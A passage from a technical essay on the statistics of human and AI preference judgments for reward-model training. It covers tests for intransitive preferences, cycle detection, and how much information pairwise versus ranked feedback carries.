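An abstention doesn't violate transitivity, so the developer should leave out every triple that contains one and report the share of pairs that the rater judged. With nine outputs, each abstention removes seven of the 84 triples. Raters probably abstain most on hard pairs, where cycles are also most likely, so a rater who abstains often can look more consistent than one who tries to judge every pair. For the same reason, the estimate for randomly missing pairs doesn't work here.

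If a rater doesn't finish a ranking, the developer should record only the pairs she ordered and shouldn't record the rest as ties. *What Makes Sentences Semantically Related* (2021) gives an example in which people pick only the best and worst of four items, which leaves one pair unordered. Ranking the top three of nine outputs settles 21 of the 36 pairs, while picking the best and worst settles 15. To compare an unfinished ranking with another, the developer can calculate tau over the pairs that both rankings order. The developer should also report the number of those pairs, because a tau of 0.9 over 15 easy pairs is much weaker evidence of stability than the same tau over all 36.

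## Telling inconsistent preferences from random error

A cycle in a rater's answers can come from cyclic preferences or from a mistake. Suppose one rater's true order is A, B, C, while another truly prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Each independently gets any pair wrong 20% of the time. If they judge each pair once, the first rater produces a cycle 16% of the time and the second 52% of the time. The second rater looks consistent almost half the time, and one cycle is weak evidence about which rater gave the answers.

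The direction of the cycles doesn't show whether a rater's preferences are inconsistent or her errors are random, either. If the first rater gets each pair wrong 10% of the time, she produces the cycle A over B, B over C, C over A nine times as often as its reverse, because that cycle takes one mistake and the reverse takes two. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the two directions are equally likely. A cycle that runs mostly one way might only show that her errors don't follow Bradley-Terry.

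Asking the same rater about each pair many times gives better evidence, because it shows how often she picks each output.

### Weak and strong stochastic transitivity

The condition that Tversky tested, weak stochastic transitivity, is

$$P(A \succ B) \geq \tfrac12 \ \text{ and } \ P(B \succ C) \geq \tfrac12 \ \text{ imply } \ P(A \succ C) \geq \tfrac12$$

Here P(A ≻ B) is the chance that she picks A over B. Strong stochastic transitivity starts from the same two conditions but requires more:

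$$P(A \succ C) \geq \max\{P(A \succ B),\, P(B \succ C)\}$$

If a rater picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 70% of the time, weak stochastic transitivity requires her to pick A over C at least 50% of the time, and strong stochastic transitivity requires at least 70%. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the rate must be about 84%.

A rater can therefore violate strong stochastic transitivity without having cyclic preferences. Singh and Davidov give an example with three outputs whose scores are one point apart, where a cyclic part of constant size is added to each step of the loop. Strong stochastic transitivity fails once the cyclic part exceeds half a point, but the preferences form a cycle only when it exceeds two points.

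A researcher also can't tell inconsistent preferences from random error just by checking whether a rater's majority choices form a cycle. If a rater is indifferent among five outputs and guesses every time, her majority choices have an 88% chance of containing at least one cycle, whether she compares each pair once or 21 times.

### A rater who changes her mind

Even a real violation of weak stochastic transitivity doesn't prove that a rater ever had cyclic preferences. Suppose she cares about accuracy on a third of occasions, length on a third and clarity on a third, and that these criteria give her the orders A, B, C, then B, C, A, and C, A, B:

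| Her order at the time | A over B | B over C | C over A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | Yes | Yes | No |
| B, C, A | No | Yes | Yes |
| C, A, B | Yes | No | Yes |
| Share of occasions | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

A person can have a transitive preference at every moment and still usually pick A over B, B over C, and C over A, if that preference changes over time. This is Condorcet's voting cycle inside one person. *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) gives the example of an academic whose student repeatedly offers her a choice between two of three meeting places. She always picks the one closer to where she taught that day. Her choices over a term look cyclic, although she follows one sensible rule.

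If the rater's criterion changes at random between questions, a third of her triples will be cyclic, compared with a quarter for someone who answers by flipping a coin.

No single set of scores can reproduce these choice rates, so a reward model has the same difficulty whether the rater's order changes over time or her preferences are cyclic. The difference matters for rankings. If she has an order at each moment, a ranking records what she preferred when she made it, though she might give a different one next week. If her preferences are cyclic, every ranking misstates at least one of them.

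### The mixture test

Regenwetter and colleagues propose a test that this changeable rater passes. They assume that she has some transitive order each time she answers, and that the orders can vary in any proportions. P(A ≻ B) is then the total probability of the orders that put A above B. For any three outputs, it follows that

$$P(A \succ B) + P(B \succ C) - P(A \succ C) \leq 1$$

Within a single order, each preference counts as 1 if the order contains it and 0 if not. An order that puts A above B and B above C must also put A above C, so the total is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. In any other order, at most one of the first two preferences holds, so the total can't exceed 1. The average over orders therefore can't exceed 1 either.

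To pass, the three choice rates around a cycle must add up to no more than 2. Three rates of two-thirds pass because they add up to exactly 2, but three rates of 70% fail because they add up to 2.1.

Some choice rates, like those in the two-thirds example, pass the mixture test but violate weak stochastic transitivity. Others do the reverse. Suppose a rater picks A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time, and A over C 70% of the time. These rates satisfy weak stochastic transitivity, but they fail the mixture test because any mixture of orders with the first two rates must put A above C at least 80% of the time.

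With three outputs, choice rates that satisfy these inequalities always fit some mixture of orders. The three rates can be plotted as a point in a cube, whose eight corners are the eight ways to answer the three comparisons with certainty. Six corners are orders and two are cycles. The inequalities exclude the two cyclic corners and the regions around them, and every remaining point is a weighted average of the six orders. Satisfying the inequalities for all triples is also sufficient with four or five outputs. With six or more, some choice rates satisfy them all but fit no mixture of orders, so a full test needs further inequalities.

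Regenwetter and colleagues applied the test to the choices of Tversky's eight participants. Six had choice rates outside the limits, but the violation was statistically significant for only one (p = 0.01). A second was borderline, with a p-value that rounds to 0.05. Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne had found in 1985 that only one of Tversky's violations of weak stochastic transitivity was significant. The usual chi-squared distribution is wrong for such tests because the best-fitting transitive rates lie on the edge of the permitted region.

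Regenwetter and colleagues suggest that the one clear violation may be due to chance. That is possible but not especially likely. If all eight people had transitive preferences, the chance that at least one of them would have a p-value of 0.01 or less would be at most 8%, or 17% counting the ten people Tversky had screened out.

They also tested 107 datasets that pooled choices from many people. Twelve fell outside the limits, four of them significantly, about as many as chance would produce. But pooled choices are weak evidence about individuals. If two-thirds of people preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, and the other third had the reverse preferences, nobody would be transitive, yet the pooled choices would still fall within the limits.

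In their own, more informative experiment, 18 people, not screened in advance, chose 20 times between each pair of gambles in three sets of five. Of the 54 sets of choices, 18 fell outside the limits, two of them significantly. Two false alarms in 54 tests would not be unusual, but both came from the same person. Two false alarms would do that only about 4% of the time by chance, so that person may really have had cyclic preferences.

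The two people whose choices significantly violated the mixture model had fewer cycles (29 and 46 in 200 triples) than another person who passed the test (55). Someone who flipped coins would average 50 cycles and also pass, because choice rates of 50% fit a mixture in which all orders are equally common. Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms*, saw randomness have this effect in 20 AI models choosing between gambles. When they raised the temperature, a setting that makes outputs more random, the models passed the mixture test in 28.1 of 30 conditions on average, up from 25.2. The researchers attribute the rise to choices closer to coin flips, not to more coherent preferences.

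Passing the test therefore doesn't show that a person's preferences are stable. *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* describes patients with damage to part of the frontal lobe, who chose up to 15 times between each pair from a set of five items. Their choices varied but were compatible with transitivity.

### Birnbaum's objection and the true-and-error model

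The mixture test uses only the overall choice rate for each pair and ignores which answers a person gave together. Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, shows what this can hide. Suppose two people each judge all three pairs in 100 separate blocks of questions:

| Answers within a block | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 33 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 33 | 0 |
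| B, C, A | 34 | 0 |
| A over B, B over C, C over A | 0 | 66 |
| B over A, C over B, A over C | 0 | 34 |
| **Overall: A over B** | 66% | 66% |
| **Overall: B over C** | 67% | 66% |
| **Overall: C over A** | 67% | 66% |

The first person is transitive in every block and the second in none, yet both pass.

Birnbaum prefers a true-and-error model, which assumes that a person has fixed preferences within a block, transitive or not, and makes independent mistakes when reporting them. The probability of a set of answers is

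$$P(\text{answers}) = \sum_T p_T \prod_i e_i^{m_i}(1 - e_i)^{1 - m_i}$$

where T runs over the eight possible sets of true preferences among three outputs, p_T is how often the person holds each set, and eᵢ is the error rate on pair i. The exponent mᵢ is 1 if the answer to pair i contradicts T and 0 if it agrees. To estimate the error rates, the researcher asks about each pair twice within a block and counts how often the two answers differ.

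In another of Birnbaum's invented examples, a person answers 200 blocks and easily passes the mixture test. But the cycle A over B, B over C, C over A appears in 71 blocks, when only 55 would be expected if her answers were independent. The true-and-error model fits almost perfectly if her true preferences follow that cycle in 66% of blocks and the order A, C, B in the other 34%, with error rates of about 20%. Every version of the model without cyclic preferences fits much worse.

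The two methods make different assumptions about independence. The mixture test assumes that each answer is drawn independently, so one answer shouldn't predict the next. Birnbaum found evidence against this in the data from the 18-person experiment. For 15 of the 18 people, two rounds of answers tended to be less alike the further apart they were, which suggests that preferences drifted during the session. The assumption is less accurate still when data from different people are pooled, because their preferences differ in lasting ways. In one study, 327 people chose between the same two gambles twice. If the answers had been independent, about 146 people would have switched, but only 71 did.

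In *Reply*, Cha, Choi and colleagues (2013) answered that Birnbaum's later tests of independence have unknown false-alarm rates and give results that don't replicate within the same participant. According to Birnbaum's response, *True-and-error models violate independence and yet they are testable*, they conceded that methods based on choice rates misdiagnose some of his invented examples, but claimed that true-and-error models also fail on such examples unless the models become untestable. Birnbaum's 2011 article already partly answers this claim. When a person's true preferences vary between blocks, the model predicts dependent answers. When each question appears twice, there are four possible combinations of answers, which leaves enough information to test the model after estimating its two parameters.

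The two sides disagree less about the facts. Birnbaum also calls the evidence against transitivity "underwhelming" and estimates that only 1% of people in one large experiment had truly cyclic preferences among the three gambles he analyzed. *Risky decision making* reports that several attempts to replicate Tversky's pattern failed. However, the true-and-error model can detect cycles when they occur. *Intransitive preferences or choice errors* (Butler, 2020) reports that when Birnbaum applied the model to an experiment by Butler and Ganna Pogrebna, the results generally supported the cycles they had found.

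Few developers could run either test on chatbot answers. Asking a rater about every pair of five answers 20 times takes 200 comparisons, and the rater would start repeating remembered verdicts long before the end. Asking about each of three pairs twice is feasible, but one prompt then gives only one block, so the developer would have to pool many prompts or raters and account for the differences between them.

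### Bayesian model comparison

An ordinary significance test can reject transitivity but can't support it. A Bayes factor can provide evidence for or against it, because it compares how probable the data are under two models. One simple way to compute it is to treat all combinations of choice rates as equally likely at first, then update on the data. The Bayes factor for transitivity against no restriction is the probability that the rates are transitive after seeing the data, divided by the same probability before seeing the data.

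With three outputs, two-thirds of all possible combinations of choice probabilities fit a mixture of orders. Even perfect data can only raise this share to 1, so the Bayes factor for transitivity can't exceed 1.5, which is negligible support. With five outputs, only 11.7% of combinations satisfy weak stochastic transitivity, so the factor can reach 8.5. Evidence against transitivity has no such limit. A researcher who wants to show that raters are transitive should therefore use more than three outputs.

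Whether choices appear to reflect inconsistent preferences or random error depends on which models the researcher compares. Regenwetter and colleagues recount that a 2005 Bayesian reanalysis of Tversky's data favored his original conclusion but did not test a mixture of orders. Cavagnaro and Davis-Stober (2014), in *Transitive in our preferences, but transitive in different ways*, observe that studies of transitivity reach different conclusions depending on how they model the variability of choices.

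*Violations of transitive preference* reports stronger evidence of cycles in risky choices. For about 20% of participants, the data better supported a model that adds up the differences between two gambles, which allows cycles. For most of those people, Bayes factors gave strong evidence against transitive models. The 20% figure is far above Birnbaum's 1%, but the two estimates come from different gambles and different models, so neither is a general rate of intransitivity or a rate for people who judge AI outputs.

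### Finding which outputs form the cycles

The tests so far give a verdict on a whole set of choices. Singh and Davidov try to identify the particular cycles. Like the Hodge decomposition, their model splits the average strength of preference for output i over output j into a difference in scores and a cyclic part, but it builds the cyclic part from individual loops:

$$\nu_{ij} = \mu_i - \mu_j + \sum_t \gamma_t\, c_t(i,j)$$

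Each t is a loop of three outputs. The term c_t(i,j) is 1 if the loop goes from i to j, −1 if it goes from j to i, and 0 if it doesn't include that pair, and γ_t is the strength of the loop. The same cyclic part can usually be written in several ways. For example, a loop through B, C and D is equivalent to a combination of three loops that all pass through A. Singh and Davidov look for the description with the fewest loops because they assume real cycles are rare.

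The method first tests whether scores alone fit the data. If not, it finds the pairs whose cyclic part differs significantly from zero and adds loops made up of three such pairs. If the model still doesn't fit, it adds loops with two such pairs, then one. A refined version also removes unnecessary loops.

In one simulation, with 20 items and 30 comparisons of each pair, the refined method got the direction of preference wrong for an average of 0.7 of the 190 pairs. A model with scores alone got 3.8 wrong, and relying on each pair's average result got 8.1 wrong. Treating every apparent cycle as real was therefore worse than ignoring cycles. The simulated preferences contained only a few true cycles, which suits the refined method.

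Singh and Davidov applied the method to the 2022–23 season of the English Premier League, in which 20 football teams each played every other team twice. They measured each result by the difference in expected goals, an estimate of the quality of each side's chances. Scores alone did not fit the results (p < 0.001), and the method selected three of 1,140 possible loops. Two are cycles. In one, Aston Villa had the advantage over Brighton, Brighton over West Ham, and West Ham over Aston Villa. The other runs from Chelsea to Liverpool to Manchester United and back to Chelsea. The third loop links Leeds, Leicester and Manchester City. It makes the score differences inconsistent but does not create a cycle, because the estimates put Manchester City ahead of both other teams.

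These loops are tentative because each pair of teams played only two matches, and the lasso, a standard alternative method, selected no loops. The model also assumes that each team's strength stays constant, so the effects of injuries or a change of manager could look like a loop.

The method would work best if raters gave numerical strengths of preference, with many judgments of every pair. Singh and Davidov sketch an extension to win-or-lose choices but leave its details and the case of missing pairs to future work.

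### A test for data with one judgment per pair

Preference datasets usually contain one judgment per pair. A developer can check whether such data contain more cycles than random error would produce:

1. Fit a transitive model such as Bradley-Terry to the judgments.
2. Use the fitted scores to simulate 1,000 datasets with the same raters, prompts and pairs.
3. Count the three-way cycles in the real dataset and in each simulated one, using the formula based on wins.
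4. If b simulated datasets have at least as many cycles as the real one, the p-value is (1 + b)/1,001.

If the fitted scores are uncertain, the developer should also vary them between simulations within the range that the data allow.

In this example with invented numbers, four AI systems each answer 100 prompts, and for each prompt one rater judges all six pairs of answers. The fitted scores are 3, 2, 1 and 0. Each prompt has four triples of answers. Under the model, the two triples with consecutive scores each form a cycle 12.7% of the time, and the other two each do so 6.1% of the time. The model therefore predicts 0.377 cycles per prompt, or about 38 across all prompts, and 95% of simulated datasets contain between 25 and 51. The real dataset contains 55. Seven of the 1,000 simulated datasets have at least that many, so p = (7 + 1)/(1,000 + 1) = 0.008.

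The raters produced about 17 more cycles than the model predicts, which is evidence against the model as a whole, not against transitivity alone. In the example, raters go against the fitted scores on 18% of judgments, mostly when two systems are close. If they instead made mistakes 18% of the time no matter how far apart the systems were, we would expect about 60 cycles, and the observed 55 would not be surprising. The developer can tell these cases apart by checking whether the best system beats the worst 95% of the time, as Bradley-Terry predicts, or 82% of the time.

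Differences between prompts can also produce more cycles than a model of random error predicts. Suppose raters with no cyclic preferences guess on the 10% of prompts where three answers are equally good and never make a mistake on the rest. Cycles then appear in 2.5% of triples, but a Bradley-Terry model fitted to all the prompts together predicts 1.6%.

The test needs an estimate of how close the outputs are in quality, which the example gets by having the same four systems answer every prompt. If each prompt has its own three outputs and one person judges each pair once, any cycle rate up to 25% could come from a transitive rater judging outputs that are close enough in quality. Fitting separate scores to each prompt doesn't help, because when a rater's answers form an order, the best-fitting score differences are infinite and the simulations just repeat her answers. The developer would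 need to repeat some questions or have other raters judge the same pairs.

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, ran a similar simulation test on seven AI models, with many judgments per pair. The models did four tasks, comparing jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. The researchers measured violations of strong stochastic transitivity instead of counting cycles, and in nearly every case found more violations than a single order with random error would produce. They propose that each model switches between several consistent orders. This can't be the whole explanation, since their mixture model found only one order for Gemma 3 12B on three of the four tasks. Strong stochastic transitivity can also fail without cycles or multiple orders, for example if similar items are easier to compare.

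### Clustering, adaptive selection and multiple tests

The simulation gives a p-value that is too small if cycles cluster in ways the model ignores. One careless rater can produce many cycles, and so can one difficult prompt, as in Gupta and Kumar's study of AI judges. Suppose five raters each judged 20 of the 100 prompts in the example, and lasting differences between raters account for 10% of the variation in cycle counts. The standard deviation of the total then rises from 6.6 to 11.2, and the p-value rises from 0.008 to about 0.07. To account for this, the developer can let choice consistency vary by rater and the gaps between outputs vary by prompt in the model.

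Adaptive selection, in which software uses earlier answers to decide which pair to show next, changes the expected number of cycles. Showing mostly pairs of similar quality produces more cycles. If the software shows A and C only after the rater has chosen A over B and B over C, a rater who guesses will complete a cycle half the time, compared with a quarter of the time when all three pairs are shown regardless of the answers. If the software skips comparisons whose results seem to follow from earlier answers, it will find no cycles. The simulation therefore has to apply the same selection rule to the simulated answers rather than reuse the real dataset's list of pairs, which depends on what the real raters chose.

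Testing many raters separately produces false alarms. At the usual 5% level, a developer who tests 20 transitive raters has up to a 64% chance of flagging at least one. Searching for striking patterns after the fact also produces false alarms. Birnbaum noticed that one of the 18 people in Regenwetter and colleagues' experiment showed the same cycle through four gambles in 12 of 20 rounds. For a cycle chosen in advance, the chance of this would be at most 0.8% if the person were transitive and their answers were independent. But five gambles contain five sets of four, which raises the limit to about 4%. Among 18 people, the chance of at least one such pattern could be as high as 50%.

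A single test on the total number of cycles avoids this problem. If the developer wants to know which raters are inconsistent, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure can limit the expected share of false alarms among the raters it flags. The developer can then give those raters new prompts, with each question repeated, and judge them only by the new answers.

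## What a reward model learns from longer rankings

Many pairs in a ranking follow from the others, so counting pairs overstates how much a reward model can learn from a longer list.

### How much information a ranking contains

The answer to a yes-or-no question carries one bit when both answers are equally likely, so six separate pairwise judgments could carry 6 bits. A ranking of four outputs also yields six pairs, but four outputs can be ordered in only 24 ways, so the ranking carries at most log₂ 24 ≈ 4.6 bits. A ranking of nine outputs yields 36 pairs but carries at most 18.5 bits.

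A ranking reaches these limits only if every order is equally likely. If one answer recommends bleach for a wool sweater, nearly every rater will put it last, so the developer learns little from its position. For three outputs with scores of 2, 1 and 0, a ranking that follows the Plackett-Luce model carries 1.96 bits on average, compared with a maximum of 2.58.

A developer cares less about bits than about how accurately the data determine the scores. Hajek, Oh and Xu (2014), in *Minimax-optimal Inference from Partial Rankings*, derive a limit on the accuracy of any unbiased estimate of Plackett-Luce scores. When the outputs are equally good, their formula implies that picking the best of r outputs is worth 2(1 − 1/r) independent pairwise comparisons. A pick from two outputs is worth one comparison, a pick from four is worth 1.5, and no pick is worth as much as two. A full ranking is a series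 of picks from a shrinking list, so its total worth is

$$N(K) = \sum_{r=2}^{K} 2\left(1 - \frac{1}{r}\right)$$

For four outputs, this is 1.5 + 1.33 + 1 = 3.8.

| Outputs ranked | Pairs | Most bits | Worth in independent comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 6 | 4.6 | 3.8 |
| 5 | 10 | 6.9 | 5.4 |
| 9 | 36 | 18.5 | 12.3 |
| 13 | 78 | 32.5 | 19.6 |

Longer lists still provide more information per output. A pair provides the equivalent of half a comparison per output shown, a ranking of four almost one, and a ranking of nine 1.4. The figure stays below two however long the list is, so a ranking always yields less than four times as much per output as a pair. In a simulation, Hajek and colleagues cut rankings of 1,024 items into progressively shorter lists. The squared error was about four times as large with pairs as with full rankings when the items were equally good, and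 about six times as large when they differed widely.

### Why the errors in the pairs are correlated

In one description of the Plackett-Luce model, the rater forms an impression of each output, with some random error, and sorts the outputs by those impressions. If she misses the most useful sentence in output A, her impression of A is too low in every pair that includes it. In a list of nine outputs, that one mistake can affect eight pairs.

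With three equally good outputs, A beats both B and C a third of the time, because each output is equally likely to come first. If the two comparisons were independent, A would win both only a quarter of the time. Under the model, any two comparisons that share an output are dependent in this way, while comparisons with no output in common are independent. In a ranking of nine outputs, each of the 36 pairs shares an output with 14 of the other 35.

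A developer who treats all the pairs as independent will therefore be too confident in the scores. For K equally good outputs, the true variance of the scores is (K + 1)/3 times what the standard Bradley-Terry calculation gives, so the standard errors are 1.3 times as large with four outputs and 1.8 times as large with nine. Giving each prompt equal weight in the loss, as the InstructGPT team did, doesn't make its pairs independent.

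Real rankings probably have another source of correlation that the model leaves out, since all 36 pairs come from one rater. If she misreads the prompt, that affects all 36 pairs. If she dislikes bullet points more than most people do, that preference can affect every pair in which only one answer uses them. Such differences would average out if each pair came from a different rater.

### Training on pairs or on the whole ranking

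A developer can avoid treating the pairs as independent by training on the Plackett-Luce probability of the whole ranking. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, compare this with splitting the ranking into all its pairs. They assume that raters follow the Plackett-Luce model and that the true score is a weighted sum of d known features of the prompt and output. They prove that both methods converge on the correct weights as the number of rankings, n, grows. For training on all pairs, the error is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than about

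$$C\sqrt{\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

where C depends on the range of possible scores but not on d or n.

Zhu and colleagues show that with enough data the whole-ranking method is the more accurate of the two, because it uses the exact probability of the rater's ranking. In their simulations with lists of four and nine, it had the smaller error, and the gap was wider with nine. Their bound for this method has an extra factor of K², where K is the list length, but they say the factor probably comes from a loose proof, so it doesn't necessarily mean that the method gets worse as lists grow.

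Training on whole rankings has a modest advantage over training on all pairs in the simplest case, where all the outputs are equally good. Training on pairs then needs about 6% more rankings of four to reach the same accuracy, or 14% more rankings of nine, and always less than a third more however long the list is. A poor choice of training settings could easily make as much difference. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* describes work by Lee, Yi and Oh in which splitting rankings into pairs was faster and gave better results in practice than the Plackett-Luce method, even though their theory was about the benefits of longer rankings. It also cites a proof by Xu and Kankanhalli that Plackett-Luce is less sensitive than Bradley-Terry to small changes in preferences that are almost certain. Such changes can cause large changes in the model's other predictions.

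Splitting a ranking into pairs gives reliable scores only if the developer keeps the right pairs. Khetan and Oh (2016), in *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation*, explain that a developer who compares the output at a given rank with one lower-ranked output must compare it with every lower-ranked output and weight those comparisons equally. Otherwise, the scores can be wrong even with unlimited data.

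A common shortcut violates this rule. Tang and Feng (2025) point out in *Beyond Pairwise* that many academic studies score several responses to a prompt and keep only the highest and the lowest. Suppose the true scores of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0, and the developer keeps only the first and last output from each ranking. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to those pairs gives scores of 3, 1.19 and 0. The order is right, but A's lead over B has grown from 1 to 1.81. These pairs exaggerate the differences because outputs finish at opposite ends of a list mostly when the rater's impressions of them were far apart. Keeping only neighboring outputs understates the differences, since A beats C in 81% of their remaining pairs instead of 88%.

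Weighting the pairs can recover most of the accuracy lost by splitting a ranking into pairs. Khetan and Oh divide each pair's weight by the number of outputs ranked below the winner. In a list of nine, the eight pairs won by the top output get a weight of 1/8 each, the seven won by the second output get 1/7 each, and the final pair gets 1. Each choice of the best remaining output then counts equally, whereas without weights the first choice counts eight times as much as the last. In their simulations of raters who ranked only the top of a list, the weighted pairs were as accurate as the Plackett-Luce method.

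### Picking a favorite, ranking the top few or ranking everything

A longer list helps much less if the rater doesn't rank all of it. If she ranks the top m of K outputs, the ranking implies m(2K − m − 1)/2 pairs, according to *From PAC to Instance-Optimal Sample Complexity in the Plackett-Luce Model* (2019). The table compares these counts with the information in the picks, again for equally good outputs:

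| What the rater reports | Pairs from 4 outputs | Worth | Pairs from 9 outputs | Worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favorite only | 3 | 1.5 | 8 | 1.8 |
| Top two in order | 5 | 2.8 | 15 | 3.5 |
| Top three in order | 6 | 3.8 | 21 | 5.2 |
| Full ranking | 6 | 3.8 | 36 | 12.3 |

A rater who only names her favorite reads five more outputs in the longer list, and the developer gains the equivalent of 0.3 comparisons.

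General theoretical results are similar. Hajek and colleagues prove that with full rankings of randomly chosen lists, the squared error falls roughly in proportion to the total number of outputs that raters rank, counting repeats, not the number of pairs. Khetan and Oh extend this to partial rankings, where the error depends on the total number of places that raters fill. So a hundred raters who each rank their top three provide about as much information from lists of nine as from lists of twenty.

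Ranking only the top outputs also leaves the reward model with poor estimates for bad ones. In a simulation by Khetan and Oh, each list held 128 items, and only the items in 16 positions were known. When those positions were spread at random through the list, the errors were about the same for strong and weak items. When they were the top 16, the errors were much larger for weak items, which rarely ranked that high. A reward model has to recognize bad outputs as well as good ones because the language model will produce both during training.

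### Assumptions that real raters break

The figures above assume that:

- every rater has the same scores in mind
- she has a strict preference between any two outputs, and these preferences form an order
- her preference between two outputs doesn't depend on what else is on the list
- she is as careful with the eighth place as with the first, and with nine outputs as with four
- her rankings are independent of one another, even if she submits hundreds.

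Real raters probably break all of these to some degree. Loss of care is the easiest to include in the calculation. If a rater's choice consistency falls to a fraction λ of its normal level, each pick among outputs of similar quality is worth about λ² times as much. Suppose she ranks nine outputs and her consistency halves after the third place. The first three picks are still worth 5.2 comparisons, but the rest are worth 1.8 instead of 7.1. The whole ranking is worth at most 7.0 comparisons instead of 12.3.

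If raters are slightly less careful throughout a longer list, that can cancel the benefit of the extra length. With 36 outputs, a developer can use nine lists of four, worth 34.5 comparisons in total, or four lists of nine, worth 49.4. The longer lists lose their advantage if the rater's consistency falls by 16%. The rater would then pick an output with a one-point lead 70% of the time instead of 73%, a difference few developers would notice.

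### Experiments with labels from AI systems

Experiments on whether longer rankings improve training have mostly used AI raters. Tang and Feng generated five responses to each of about 64,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public dataset, and had an existing reward model rank them. They then trained language models on the rankings without fitting a new reward model. GPT-4.1-mini compared the trained models' answers with those of older GPT-4 models.

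Besides direct preference optimization (DPO), they tested a method based on the Mallows-RMJ model. In that model, the chance of choosing an output depends on its place in an underlying order and not on the gaps between scores. With two outputs, the better one wins with the same probability whether it is slightly better or far better. These are the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on two sets of test questions, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard:

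| Method and data from each ranking of five | AlpacaEval win rate | Adjusted for length | Arena-Hard win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, best against worst | 40.2% | 41.2% | 32.6% |
| DPO, all pairs implied by the top two | 38.5% | 33.0% | 29.6% |
| Mallows, best against worst | 48.7% | 39.3% | 36.5% |
| Mallows, favorite of five | 51.2% | 39.2% | 36.3% |
| Mallows, top two | 53.0% | 42.0% | 37.2% |
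| Mallows, top three | 52.6% | 41.1% | 37.7% |
| Mallows, top four | 51.1% | 39.9% | 37.4% |

Using the top two gave the best results on AlpacaEval, and using the top three was marginally ahead on Arena-Hard. Tang and Feng suggest that lower places are harder to order and so add noise. The evidence that any one number is best is weak, though. The unadjusted AlpacaEval rates have standard errors of about 1.7 points, so the top two, three and four are hard to tell apart. When GPT-5-mini judged the Arena-Hard answers, the Mallows method scored 27.4% with the best and worst responses and 25.8% with the top two, about the same as ordinary DPO at 25.9%.

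The choice of method also mattered more than the amount of feedback. On the same best-and-worst pairs, the Mallows method beat DPO by 8.5 points on AlpacaEval, and moving from those pairs to the top two added another 4.3 points.

Splitting into all pairs did worst and took 11.5 hours of training instead of 1.5. This result is worse than statistical theory predicts, since splitting should lose little information. It may have happened because the same responses appeared in many separate updates, the same problem that made InstructGPT's first reward model overfit.

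Every method in the table started from the same rankings of five responses. Even the pairwise methods needed all five scores to find the best and worst. The experiment therefore compares ways of using a ranking the developer already has, and can't show whether longer rankings are worth paying people for. The reward model that ranked the responses also doesn't get tired, so the experiment doesn't measure how human raters become less careful as they tire.

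The robotics experiment in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* comes closer to testing list size itself. GPT-5.6 Luna, a vision-language model, ranked three, four or five images of a simulated robot arm by how much of the task the arm had completed. The researchers trained one reward model on the Plackett-Luce probabilities and another on all the pairs, with the same number of queries for each. In each of three environments, at least one Plackett-Luce list size matched or beat the other methods' average success rate, and the best one reached 86%.

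That comparison favors Plackett-Luce, because taking the best of three list sizes in each environment gives it three chances to do well by luck. A ranking query also shows more images than a pairwise query, so the same number of queries means more images to judge. An AI model can rank five images with little more compute than it needs to compare two, but a person may need much longer.

### More outputs or more prompts

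A developer with a fixed budget has to choose between ranking more outputs for each prompt and collecting rankings for more prompts. Longer rankings give more information about each prompt, but a reward model also has to score answers to prompts that no rater has seen.

Suppose the developer wants to learn how much raters value brevity on average. The answer varies by prompt, since people may want a short answer about washing wool and a long one about a rental contract. If raters judge m prompts and each list is worth N comparisons, the squared error of the estimated average is

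$$\frac{\tau^2 + 1/N}{m}$$

where τ² is the variation between prompts and the squared error from a single comparison is 1. With 36 outputs to show, the developer's options compare as follows (squared errors multiplied by 100):

| Variation between prompts (τ²) | 18 prompts, 2 outputs each | 9 prompts, 4 outputs each | 4 prompts, 9 outputs each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.6 | 2.9 | **2.0** |
| 0.25 | 6.9 | **5.7** | 8.3 |
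| 1 | **11.1** | 14.0 | 27.0 |

If raters value brevity equally on every prompt, the longest lists are best. Lists of four are better than the longest lists once τ² exceeds about 0.06, and pairs are best once it exceeds about 0.5. Using more prompts is therefore safer when a developer doesn't know how much preferences vary, although writing or collecting new prompts takes extra work.

A developer's choice of prompts can matter as much as the number of prompts. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets. They tested the models on UltraFeedback prompts, using an AI system's judgments as the correct answers. Models trained on UltraFeedback itself were 82.2% accurate, compared with 78.4% for those trained on a dataset of Reddit posts, and 74.0% and 74.8%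 for those trained on two datasets that focus more on safety.

Pukdee and colleagues explain such gaps with two quantities, margin and connectivity. The margin is the difference between two outputs' scores, and a large margin makes a pair easy to order correctly. Connectivity measures how well the training comparisons constrain the score differences that matter in the test. When connectivity is low, two reward models can fit the training data equally well but differ on the test prompts. The safety datasets had large margins but low connectivity to UltraFeedback. More outputs for the same safety prompts might not have helped much, because those prompts would still not have covered the general questions in the test.

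Zhu and colleagues prove that collecting more data does not always make up for poor coverage. In their example with four possible outputs, choosing the one with the highest estimated score falls short of the best choice by at least 0.1 points on average, however many comparisons the developer collects. The reward model can overrate an output that the data barely cover, so they propose lowering the estimated scores of outputs that are unlike those in the data.

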